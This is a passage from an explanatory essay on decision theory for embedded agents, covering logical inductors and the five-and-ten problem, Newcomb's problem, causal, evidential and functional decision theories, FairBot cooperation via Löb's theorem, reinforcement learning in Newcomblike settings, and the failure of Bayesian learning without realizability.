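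The first obstacle is that nobody observes the results of acts the agent does not take. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets correctly that the $5 bill will yield $5 if the agent takes it, but it also bets that the $10 bill will yield nothing if the agent takes it. The market's prices follow these bets, so the agent takes the $5. The bets about the $10 are then void because the agent did not take it. The trader loses nothing, so it can make the same bets every round, and the agent keeps taking the $5 forever.

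With exploration, the agent learns to take the $10 nearly always, so Garrabrant changed the payments. The agent now receives its bill plus $100 multiplied by the probability that the market assigned to its taking the $5. That probability is fixed before the agent chooses, so whenever the agent explores, it finds that taking the $10 earns $5 more. It settles on the $10 and, if it explores 1% of the time, earns about $11 a round. An agent that nearly always took the $5 would earn about $104 a round.

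The second obstacle involves a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the agent knows and a powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent receives the bill it takes plus a bonus of up to $100, in proportion to how probable the predictor thinks it is that the agent takes the $5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, which would earn $5 half the time and $110 the other half, an average of $57.50. But Garrabrant's agent learns to take the $10 every time, and averages $10, because there is no bonus when the bit is 0, and when it is 1 the agent can't affect what it would have done with a 0. Before it learned the bit, it would have wanted to commit to the better policy. An ordinary Bayesian agent can go back to its prior and choose a policy from there, but Garrabrant knew of no way to do this with a logical inductor, because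 its beliefs do not have the form of a prior updated on evidence.

The first obstacle is probably less serious than the second. The rich trader is a worst case, and Garrabrant showed only that such a market can exist. Commenters on his post also observed that an inductor would get the original five-and-ten problem right if it assigned probability 1 to whatever it had already proved. This doesn't help an agent with too little computing power to prove what its acts lead to, which is the case the research was meant for. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* sketches an agent that learns partly from what other agents in the same series did. But each agent acts without observing anything, so the scheme leaves out the secret bit.

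### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Philosophers were arguing about self-prediction in the 1970s. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that an agent should not assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent cannot be certain it will or won't take a particular option, from a strong thesis, that it cannot assign any probability to taking it.

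Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent's probabilities for its own acts have no use, because the agent takes the act it likes best, however probable that act was. He also argues that betting can't measure these probabilities. We can normally measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the odds at which they will bet on it, but this fails for their own acts. Suppose someone offers you a bet that costs $12 and pays $18 if you take the $5 bill instead of the $10. You should accept, take the $5 and finish with $11. Another bet costs $4 and pays $6. The odds are the same, but now you would finish with $7, so you should refuse the bet and take the $10. Whether you accept depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds, so we can't infer a probability from the odds you accept.

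Levi argues that an agent that prefers the $10 would pay anything up to a dollar for a bet that pays a dollar if it takes the $10, since it can accept the bet and then take the $10. If betting odds measure probability, the agent is certain that it will take the $10. By the weak thesis, the $5 is then not an option. The same would happen in every choice, so only the best acts would ever be options, and a rule for choosing between options would never rule anything out. Levi concludes that the agent should not assign probabilities to its own acts while choosing between them.

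Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together does not imply being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he should not accelerate. Similarly, an agent with any doubt about taking the $10 should not pay a full dollar for the bet. In his view, the arguments show only that bets are a bad way to measure belief when the offer of a bet changes what the agent will do. An agent's probabilities for its own choices may also be useful, because the agent can save time by thinking less about options it is unlikely to choose.

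Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answered that a deliberating agent controls both the bet and the act, so it has no reason to doubt that it will carry out both. He accepted that an agent could hold probabilities for its own acts without contradiction, but considered them "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that much of the dispute is about words. Levi is right if a probability is defined as a disposition to bet, but wrong if the definition is slightly broader.

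The designer of an agent has a problem under either definition, because a program that can read its own code may predict its own choice whether or not it has any use for the prediction. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting a choice from making one. It imagines a volunteer with a brain implant through which neuroscientists control her thoughts and behaviour. They tell her that they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. Their plan is evidence that she will walk, so she can predict the walk, but she has not decided on it, because a decision would rest on reasons for walking. The agent that takes the $5 confuses prediction with decision, because its only "reason" for leaving the $10 is a fact that follows from its leaving the $10.

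Rabinowicz suggests that a mind might keep prediction and choice apart by having one part that estimates probabilities and another that chooses, with predictions about its own acts hidden from the part that chooses. Demski also thinks that people manage by being "selectively blind" to what they know about themselves. It is hard to specify what an agent should ignore. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, listed this kind of reasoning, about what would follow from something logically impossible, as one of two promising research directions.

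### Savage against Jeffrey and Bolker

The two main mathematical frameworks for decision theory differ on whether an agent's own acts have probabilities. In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) compare the two from the point of view of an agent that is part of the world. They say a framework should include every proposition the agent can consider, even those about itself ("richness"), and leave out whatever the agent considers impossible ("austerity").

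Leonard Savage's framework of 1954 has a set of states, which describe everything outside the agent's control, and a set of consequences. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. For the delivery robot choosing between two routes, the states are "gate open" and "gate shut", and the consequences are journeys of 10, 18 and 40 minutes. The short way is the function that gives 10 minutes if the gate is open and 40 if it is shut. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, then the agent ranks acts by

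$$\sum_{s} P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

where *P*(*s*) is the probability of state *s* and *u*(*f*(*s*)) is the utility of what act *f* leads to in that state. Only states have probabilities, so the formula never divides by the probability of an act, and 0/0 cannot arise.

Herrmann and colleagues object that the framework is neither rich, since the robot can't have a belief about "I take the short way", nor austere, since Savage's proof requires the robot to have preferences over every function from states to consequences. With two states and three consequences there are nine such functions, including one for a nonexistent route that takes 40 minutes if the gate is open and 10 if it is shut.

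Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, writing in the 1960s, put everything into one collection of propositions. "The gate is shut" and "I take the short way" both belong to it, and both have probabilities. The utility of a proposition *A* is

$$U(A) = \frac{v(A)}{P(A)}$$

where *v*(*A*) adds up the utilities of all the ways in which *A* could be true, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely to go either way, and still gives the gate a 20% chance of being shut. Then "short way, gate open" has probability 0.4 and "short way, gate shut" has 0.1. So *v* is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−40) = −8, and dividing by 0.5 gives −16, the same answer as the standard calculation. If the robot thinks it has only a 5% chance of going the short way, *v* is −0.8, and −0.8 divided by 0.05 is again −16. The answer stays the same as long as the chance is above zero.

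When an act has probability zero, the formula would give 0/0. Jeffrey and Bolker avoid this by leaving out every proposition with probability zero. But an agent that is certain it will take the $5 then has no proposition "I take the $10" to evaluate, so it cannot discover its mistake. Rabinowicz mentions that an agent could instead assign probabilities to outcomes given an act even when the act itself has probability zero. This avoids the division but doesn't constrain those probabilities, so the belief "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is as acceptable as the truth.

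When a commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* raised the conflict between austerity and counterfactuals, one reply defended it as an advantage. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other empty, and learns after each choice what was in both. "I should have gone into the other room" can then be read as a lesson for next time instead of a claim about something that could not have happened. This reading depends on the agent learning what was in both rooms. In Garrabrant's market, nobody finds out what the $10 bill would have yielded, so nobody can learn such a lesson.

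If Levi is right, Jeffrey's framework is unacceptable as a theory of choice and Savage's survives. Levi also defends Savage against the complaint that his theory treats acts as a separate kind of thing. The theory separates acts from states only within a single decision problem, so the same proposition can be an act in one problem and a state in another. The robot can treat tomorrow's route as an uncertain fact today and as a choice tomorrow. Herrmann and colleagues do not claim that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework solves every problem of embedded agency. Herrmann thinks it needs something more to represent how an agent comes to see itself as controlling anything.

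Savage's approach works better for the two bills. A designer can write down what each bill yields and keep the agent's predictions about itself out of the calculation. This is harder when the payment depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, because Savage's states are supposed to cover whatever the agent does not control, and the designer has to decide whether an accurate prediction of that choice counts as one of them.

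## How should an agent choose when others can predict or copy it?

Predictions of an agent's choice are hard for decision theory to handle because the agent can't change a past prediction, yet an accurate one will match whatever the agent does. Copies raise the same problem, since an agent can't causally affect its copy's choice, yet the copy will do the same as the agent.

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor with a good record has already predicted its choice. If she expected the agent to take only box B, she put the million in, and if she expected it to take both, she left box B empty. She has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

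Agents that take only box B usually leave with $1 million, and agents that take both boxes usually leave with $1,000, which seems a good reason to take only box B. But the $1 million is already either in box B or not, and in both cases taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

### How good the predictor has to be

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *R*, whichever choice the agent makes. If the agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction, the expected values are

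$$V(\text{one box}) = R \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$V(\text{both}) = (1-R) \times 1{,}001{,}000 + R \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,R$$

Taking one box is better when 2,000,000 *R* is more than 1,001,000, which means *R* is above 0.5005. So the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time, which is slightly better than chance.

Nozick thought that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal (2026) doubts this in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, and discusses a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. The program did not exist, and the stakes were about a dollar, but 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule could have predicted the choices from the earlier answers with about 70%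 accuracy. That figure is probably too high because they had picked the rule to fit those same answers, but a real predictor would need far less accuracy than that.

### Three ways to calculate expected utility

The formula for expected utility uses the probability of an outcome "given the act", and Newcomb's problem is where the readings of that phrase come apart. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, writes three decision theories side by side, with a different symbol for each reading. In his notation, *s* is a state of the world, such as "box B is full", and *a* is an act:

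$$\text{Evidential:}\quad \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\,U(a,s)$$

$$\text{Causal:}\quad \sum_{s} P(s \setminus a)\,U(a,s)$$

$$\text{Functional:}\quad \sum_{s} P(s \dagger a)\,U(a,s)$$

Evidential decision theory uses the probability that the agent would give to *s* on learning that it does *a*. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so an evidential agent takes one box.

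Causal decision theory uses the probability that *s* would hold if the agent were to do *a*, counting only what the act causes. Taking a box doesn't change what is in it, so if *q* is the probability that box B is already full, taking only box B is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. A causal agent therefore takes both, whatever *q* is.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that the agent computes. The agent asks what would happen if that function gave a different output wherever anyone computes or predicts it. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with a good model of the agent will reach the same conclusion as the agent. An agent following this theory therefore compares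 taking one box, with box B probably full, to taking both, with box B probably empty, and takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the theories to a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason in exactly the same way. The twins can't communicate, and each cares only about her own money.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
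| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

A causal agent defects because its choice has no effect on its twin and defecting yields $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Its twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. An evidential agent cooperates because its cooperation would be very good evidence that its twin cooperates. A functional agent cooperates because both twins compute the same function, so a different output would change both choices. Evidential and functional agents each get $1,000,000 when they play against their own twins.

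The evidential and functional agents have made the same choices so far, but they differ in the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary case in which smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of other people get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Causal and functional agents smoke, because smoking doesn't affect whether they have the lesion and the lesion doesn't contain a model of their reasoning.

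| | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Cooperate | Refrain |
| Causal | Both boxes | Defect | Smoke |
| Functional | One box | Cooperate | Smoke |

Evidential decision theorists reply that if the lesion works by producing a craving, an agent that has already noticed its craving learns nothing more from lighting a cigarette, and so it can smoke. But a predictor still differs from a lesion, as Yudkowsky and Soares show by considering which binding promises a causal agent would make. The agent would promise to take one box if the promise took effect before the prediction, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill box B. It would refuse to promise not to smoke, because that would cost it $1,000 and leave its risk of cancer unchanged.

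### The case for taking both boxes

Causal decision theorists know that agents like theirs leave with less money. They usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone could say this about any problem a theory handles badly. They agree it would be unfair to pay agents for reasoning in a particular way, for example by rewarding only those that pick the first option in alphabetical order on principle. But Newcomb's predictor cares only about which boxes the agent takes, and any agent can take one box.

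Neal has a stronger argument for both boxes, which starts from how a predictor might really work. She could sort people into groups and find out how often each group takes one box. (To do this she would have to fool a large sample of people into thinking that her predictions were already accurate, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past winners.) In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor always fills box B for the smaller group and fills it at random 13.9% of the time for the larger one. She is then right about 77% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take both. The average winnings follow from these figures:

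| | Box B is full | Average from one box | Average from both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 13.9% of the time | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group | Always | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 31% of the time | $770,000 | $231,000 |

People who take one box do far better on average across the whole population, but $1,000 worse within each group. Their overall average is higher only because most of them come from the smaller group, and nobody changes groups by giving up $1,000. Even an evidential agent would take both boxes once it knew its group, whichever group that was, so it seems odd for it to take one box merely because it doesn't know. The evidential calculation is therefore wrong here, or at least hard to defend. A functional agent can agree, since this predictor does not model anyone's reasoning.

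Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious and has the same experience as the real agent, the agent can't tell which of the two it is. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that it is the simulation and wants the real agent to have the money. If it is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in that box, and if it is real, choosing one box loses $1,000. Causal reasoning then favours one box, and would still do so if the chance of being the simulation were only about one in a thousand. Neal concludes that causal decision theory gives the right answer in every version of the problem.

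Although he considers this kind of simulation far-fetched for humans, it is routine for a program on a server, because an operator can run a copy first and see what it does. The argument may not require consciousness either. It may be enough that the program can't distinguish a test run from a real one and has preferences about what happens in the real one.

### Choosing a policy before observing

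In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without seeing the prediction. In counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, the agent learns the result of a coin toss before it chooses. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her after heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

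Both causal and evidential agents refuse. They know that the coin landed heads, so paying loses $100 and gains nothing. But before the toss, and with a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. With an imperfect predictor, paying is still the better policy as long as she is right more than 50.5% of the time.

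An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best according to its prior and follows it whatever it observes, so it pays the $100. Garrabrant's agent with the secret bit needed to reason this way because its bonus depended on what it would have done with the other bit. A causal agent could get the same benefit by binding itself to pay, but unlike an updateless agent, it would have to foresee the need and bind itself before the predictor studied it.

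An updateless agent can still use evidence, because the policy it chooses can make its actions depend on what it observes. MacAskill worried that such an agent would ignore evidence. In his example, someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Judged by the old beliefs, it seems that this person should choose avocado. Demski replied that "choose whichever I turn out to like" is itself a policy, and a better one than "always choose avocado" even by the old beliefs. Updating and choosing a policy in advance lead to the same choice here, but they lead to different choices when something else in the world depends on what the agent would do after an observation that it may never make.

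### Objections to functional decision theory

Functional agents as Yudkowsky and Soares describe them also stick to the best policy after learning the facts. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the results "insane". Suppose an agent can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Schwarz says of course it should pay. A functional agent refuses because blackmailers rarely target agents they expect to refuse. Schwarz answers that the blackmail has already happened, so the agent can no longer avoid it.

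A commenter replied that a perfect predictor would never blackmail an agent that was going to refuse. Schwarz had in mind predictors who sometimes make mistakes. The commenter answered that refusing would then lead to ruin less often than it prevented blackmail. Schwarz granted that purely selfish functional agents may often do better on average, but he didn't accept average success as the test of a rational choice. He admitted that neither side could prove its test was right.

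MacAskill's Bomb case is more extreme. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but the agent can see a bomb in that box and will certainly burn to death if it chooses it. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take Right. If she had predicted Left, there would be no bomb. Everyone else in the universe is now gone, so the choice can't affect anyone else's future behaviour.

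A functional agent takes Left. This breaks what MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome. Demski defends the choice by evaluating policies from the prior. An agent whose policy is to take Left almost never meets a bomb and always saves the $100 that taking Right costs. By that measure, Left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski adds that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge a policy across all the situations that process can produce.

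Another commenter noticed that the case is ambiguous about what the predictor's simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, an updateless agent can have the policy "take Left if it is empty and Right if there is a bomb". An agent with this policy that finds a bomb pays $100 and lives. The disagreement remains only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

Schwarz's oddest case has no predictor. An agent is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make it miserable but preferring misery to not existing. It believes that its father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output were not to have children, the father would probably have had none and the agent would not exist, so an agent that follows the theory has children and is miserable. A commenter objected that the grandfather must have been in the same position, and his father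 too, so the story could never have begun. That objection works only if every ancestor certainly followed the theory. Schwarz had assumed only a significant probability that the father did, and he sees no sense in which functional agents do better.

Bomb may not persuade anyone who already accepts judging policies in advance. I think the more serious problem is that nobody has said how to calculate *P*(*s* † *a*). If my function in fact outputs *Right*, then "My function outputs *Left*" is a mathematical falsehood, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. The same difficulty led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to conclude that the $10 bill was worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is an open problem, and MacAskill calls the theory a "promissory note" until somebody solves it.

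They also claim that causal decision theory has a similar defect, because a causal agent must imagine its act changing while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, arguing that a causal agent that considers taking one box imagines its decision procedure choosing one box. A later critique, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), argues that a causal agent holds fixed only the facts about what depends causally on its act, and not the starting conditions of the world. The agent therefore never has to imagine those conditions determining one act while it takes another.

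It is also unclear when two physical processes compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign minus sign means "positive", but different functions if it means what ours does. He thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which meaning is right. He also imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so a functional agent should take both boxes. If we gradually make her method more sophisticated, at some point a tiny change must switch the agent's right choice from both boxes to one.

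Demski thinks other theories face these difficulties too, especially when an agent can prove things about its own program. Updateless choice avoids them when a designer can write down how the predictor responds to each policy, as in Bomb or counterfactual mugging. It does not yet cover several agents reasoning about one another, or uncertainty about the results of computations.

### Judging the act and judging the agent

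Much of this argument is about what a decision theory should assess. MacAskill says that causal decision theory assesses acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would serve an agent best over its lifetime. A causal theorist can assess procedures too. She can hold that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but that it is better to be the sort of agent that cooperates if others can tell what sort they are facing.

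Schwarz suggests that people building an agent change what it cares about rather than its decision theory. A causal agent that cares about its twin as much as about itself will cooperate with it, and one that would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises. That claim is less convincing for software that people can copy and test.

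Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, formalizes the designer's question. He represents a problem as a set of equations, each showing how one variable depends on its causes. The variables include the agent's decision theory, its act and the prediction. He then imagines a policy-maker who makes everyone adopt the same theory, and compares the average results under different theories. He proves that causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory if the agents' beliefs are correct and their theory affects the outcome only through their acts.

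In Newcomb's problem the theory can also affect the outcome through the prediction. Let *x* be the sure $1,000 and *z* the possible $1,000,000. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor would expect an agent to take both boxes if everyone were causal than if everyone were evidential. Causal agents gain *x* by taking the extra box and lose *z*Δ through the emptier box B, so they do better on average when

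$$\Delta < \frac{x}{z} = 0.001$$

If the predictor relies only on facts that a change of decision theory would not alter, such as where someone was born, Δ is zero and causal agents do better. If she simulates the agent, Δ is close to 1 and evidential agents do much better. The threshold is 0.001, which is also how much the 50.05% predictor's chance of being right exceeds her chance of being wrong. But the evidential calculation uses how well predictions match choices, while Sjölander's uses how much predictions would change if the agents were different. These two quantities can differ greatly, as they do in Neal's example of the two groups.

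Sjölander also proposes "personal" decision theory, in which an agent maximises its own utility rather than the average utility of its population. It does better than causal decision theory when the same act helps some people and harms others, but the two theories give the same answer in Newcomb's problem. His framework covers only single choices by agents who act independently, so it doesn't cover the twins. A causal theorist could also accept the whole framework and still take both boxes once the predictor has gone, because the formula ranks theories to install rather than acts.

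### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose two programs play the twins' game and each can read the other's source code before it chooses. They can then check whether they reason alike, whereas the twins have to trust that they do. One simple program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects even against a program whose code differs from its own only by an extra space.

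A program usually called FairBot is more flexible. It looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots might seem doomed to wait for each other. Löb's theorem shows that they aren't:

1. Let *P* be the sentence "both programs cooperate", and suppose the proof system proves *P*.
2. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and *P* is true.
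3. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves *P*, and both programs cooperate.

Programs with a time limit again need the version of the theorem for limited proofs. If the proof system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn FairBot $1,000 more.

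None of this requires functional decision theory. An agent using causal decision theory that had to pick a program to play for it could pick FairBot, because the other program reads the code, so choosing the code causally affects what the other program does. But the method needs programs simple enough to prove things about, and proving what a neural network will do is much harder than reading its weights.

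### What an agent learns from reward

Many artificial agents learn which actions earn the most reward by trying them, without applying a decision theory. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study what such agents learn when rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions. They give the example of a self-driving car that tests two driving styles by driving carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so the test may well favour careful driving. Once many careful cars are on the road, drivers learn to cut in front of them, and careful driving works less well than it did in the test.

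Bell and colleagues consider value-based agents, which keep an estimate of how much reward each action brings and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* with which the agent takes one box. With probability *p* she fills box B, which is then worth 10 units of reward, and box A is always worth 5. The average rewards are

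$$\text{one box: } 10p \qquad \text{both boxes: } 10p + 5 \qquad \text{whole policy: } 5 + 5p$$

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But for every value of *p*, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. An agent that learns this will take both more often, and the predictor will fill box B less often. If the agent ends up always taking both, it earns 5.

Their theorem generalizes this. Suppose the agent eventually takes only actions with the highest estimated value, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Then any policy it settles on must be "ratifiable", which means that no other action would earn more while the agent follows that policy. If another action did earn more, the agent would learn this from its accurate estimates and change its policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy,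 so an agent that meets these conditions can't settle on the best policy.

A learning agent's policy may never settle. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, while Death predicts its policy and waits in the city where he expects to find it. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with equal probability. An agent that nearly always takes whichever action currently looks best never does this, so its policy keeps changing. Agents that choose more randomly at first can do better. In simulations of a variant where the best policy was to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, they reliably learned that policy if their randomness decreased slowly enough.

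But value-based agents don't always behave like causal ones. If the predictor foresees each choice with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't outwit her by randomising, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which taking one box earns more on average, so the same agent would learn to take one box. Oesterheld (2019) shows that the source of the reward can also matter. If an overseer scores an agent by the expected utility of its actions, the agent's behaviour may reflect the overseer's decision theory as well as its own.

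Bell and colleagues proved their main results for simple agents. They did not study methods that adjust a policy directly, which developers commonly use to train language models. In principle, an agent could avoid the problem by learning how much reward each whole policy earns, but there are far more policies than actions to try. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and describes a working agent for small problems of this kind. That agent plans for the worst case among several possible worlds because it can't assume that its hypotheses include the true one.

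## Why does Bayesian learning fail in a world that contains the learner?

Bayesian updating can't add a hypothesis that was missing from the start, like the delivery robot's burst pipe. If none of an agent's hypotheses is true, the agent can become almost certain of something false. A designer can often fix this by adding the missing hypothesis, but that may be impossible when the world contains the learner itself, or another learner trying to predict it.

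### What realizability guarantees

Suppose hypothesis *i* has prior weight *wᵢ* and assigns probability *μᵢ*(*x*) to each sequence *x* of observations. The agent's own probability for *x* is the weighted average *ξ*(*x*), which can't be smaller than any one of its terms:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x) \;\ge\; w_j\,\mu_j(x)$$

Computer scientists call this property dominance. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives two guarantees from it.

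One guarantee concerns log loss, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. A probability of ½ loses 1 bit, ¼ loses 2 bits, and 1 loses nothing. By dominance, the agent's total loss never exceeds that of hypothesis *j* by more than log₂(1/*wⱼ*) bits. If the hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/8, the agent loses at most 3 bits more than the hypothesis does, however many forecasts it makes and whatever the world is like.

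The other guarantee is that, under realizability, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. If hypothesis *j* is the true one, any forecast that departs from its probabilities adds to the agent's expected loss. These additions can't total more than 3 bits, so with probability 1 the departures shrink towards zero. According to Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), AIXI's mixture of all computable hypotheses makes at most about 1,400 wrong predictions in total if a 1,000-bit program generates the observations.

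Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI needn't assume that its world is computable, because the bound on its log loss holds in any world and guarantees predictions nearly as good as those of any computable predictor. But the bound covers only predictions, and the existing results about how well AIXI acts all assume realizability. If all of an agent's hypotheses are bad, it can also do nearly as well as the best of them and still do badly.

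### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches a fair coin and has two hypotheses, equally likely at first. Either the coin lands heads 1/3 of the time, or it lands heads 2/3 of the time. Heads is twice as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them:

$$\text{odds of 2/3 against 1/3} = 2^{\,\text{heads} - \text{tails}}$$

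If 100 tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails, the agent favours one false hypothesis over the other by odds of 2¹⁰, or 1024, to 1. A fair coin lands heads at least 55 times in 18% of such runs and at most 45 times in another 18%, so in more than a third of runs the agent favours one false hypothesis over the other by at least 1024 to 1.

More tosses don't help. Here is one way the tosses might continue:

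| Tosses so far | Heads | Odds of 2/3 against 1/3 | Agent's probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 55 | 1024 to 1 | 0.666 |
| 200 | 100 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 300 | 145 | 1 to 1024 | 0.334 |

The difference between the number of heads and the number of tails is a random walk. With probability 1, it returns to zero infinitely often and eventually passes any given size in both directions. After 10,000 tosses, a difference of 100 is ordinary, and it gives odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 in favor of one hypothesis. So the agent swings forever between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

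The agent's first forecast was exactly right, because the average of 1/3 and 2/3 is 1/2, but learning made its forecasts worse. Once the odds reach 1024 to 1 in favor of 2/3, the agent would pay 66 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads and is worth 50 cents. The bound on log loss still holds, so the agent's total loss is never more than 1 bit above that of the better of its two hypotheses. But after 10,000 tosses, even the better hypothesis has typically lost about 800 bits more than a forecaster who says "one half" every time.

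A statistician would be suspicious after the first 100 tosses, since a coin that favours heads 2 to 1 gives 55 heads or fewer only about 1% of the time. The agent would not be, because Bayes' rule only compares its hypotheses with one another. Adding a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair, would fix the problem. With equal priors, the same 55 heads would favour it over the 2/3 hypothesis by about 11 to 1.

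Demski and Garrabrant write that without realizability, an agent may also estimate averages and hidden quantities badly and misidentify what causes what. They worry more about agents too small to hold any true hypothesis about their world than about examples with coins.

### A world that runs a copy of the predictor

An agent with unlimited memory could try to consider every computable hypothesis. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal formal method for learning from experience.

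Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof, which works for any predictor that a computer can run. Suppose an engineer connects a lamp to a computer that runs a copy of the predictor and receives the same observations. Each minute, the copy calculates the probability that the lamp will be on. If the answer is above 0.5, the computer turns the lamp off, and otherwise it turns the lamp on. The predictor therefore never assigns a probability above 0.5 to what happens, so its log loss is at least 1 bit every minute. Reversing its forecasts after repeated errors doesn't help, because the copy reverses them too. If the predictor always forecasts 0.5, the lamp stays on and the loss is still 1 bit every minute.

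Yet the lamp follows a computable rule, and a program that contained this rule would predict it perfectly. If the predictor were a Bayesian mixture that gave this program any positive weight, its total loss would stay below a fixed bound. The loss grows without bound, so the program isn't on the predictor's list.

The missing program is only slightly longer than the predictor, since it consists of the predictor plus an instruction to do the opposite. A designer can't fix this by adding the program, because that would change the predictor, and the engineer could then connect the lamp to a copy of the new predictor. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the same problem with a map of a road still under construction. The builders read the map and build the road somewhere else.

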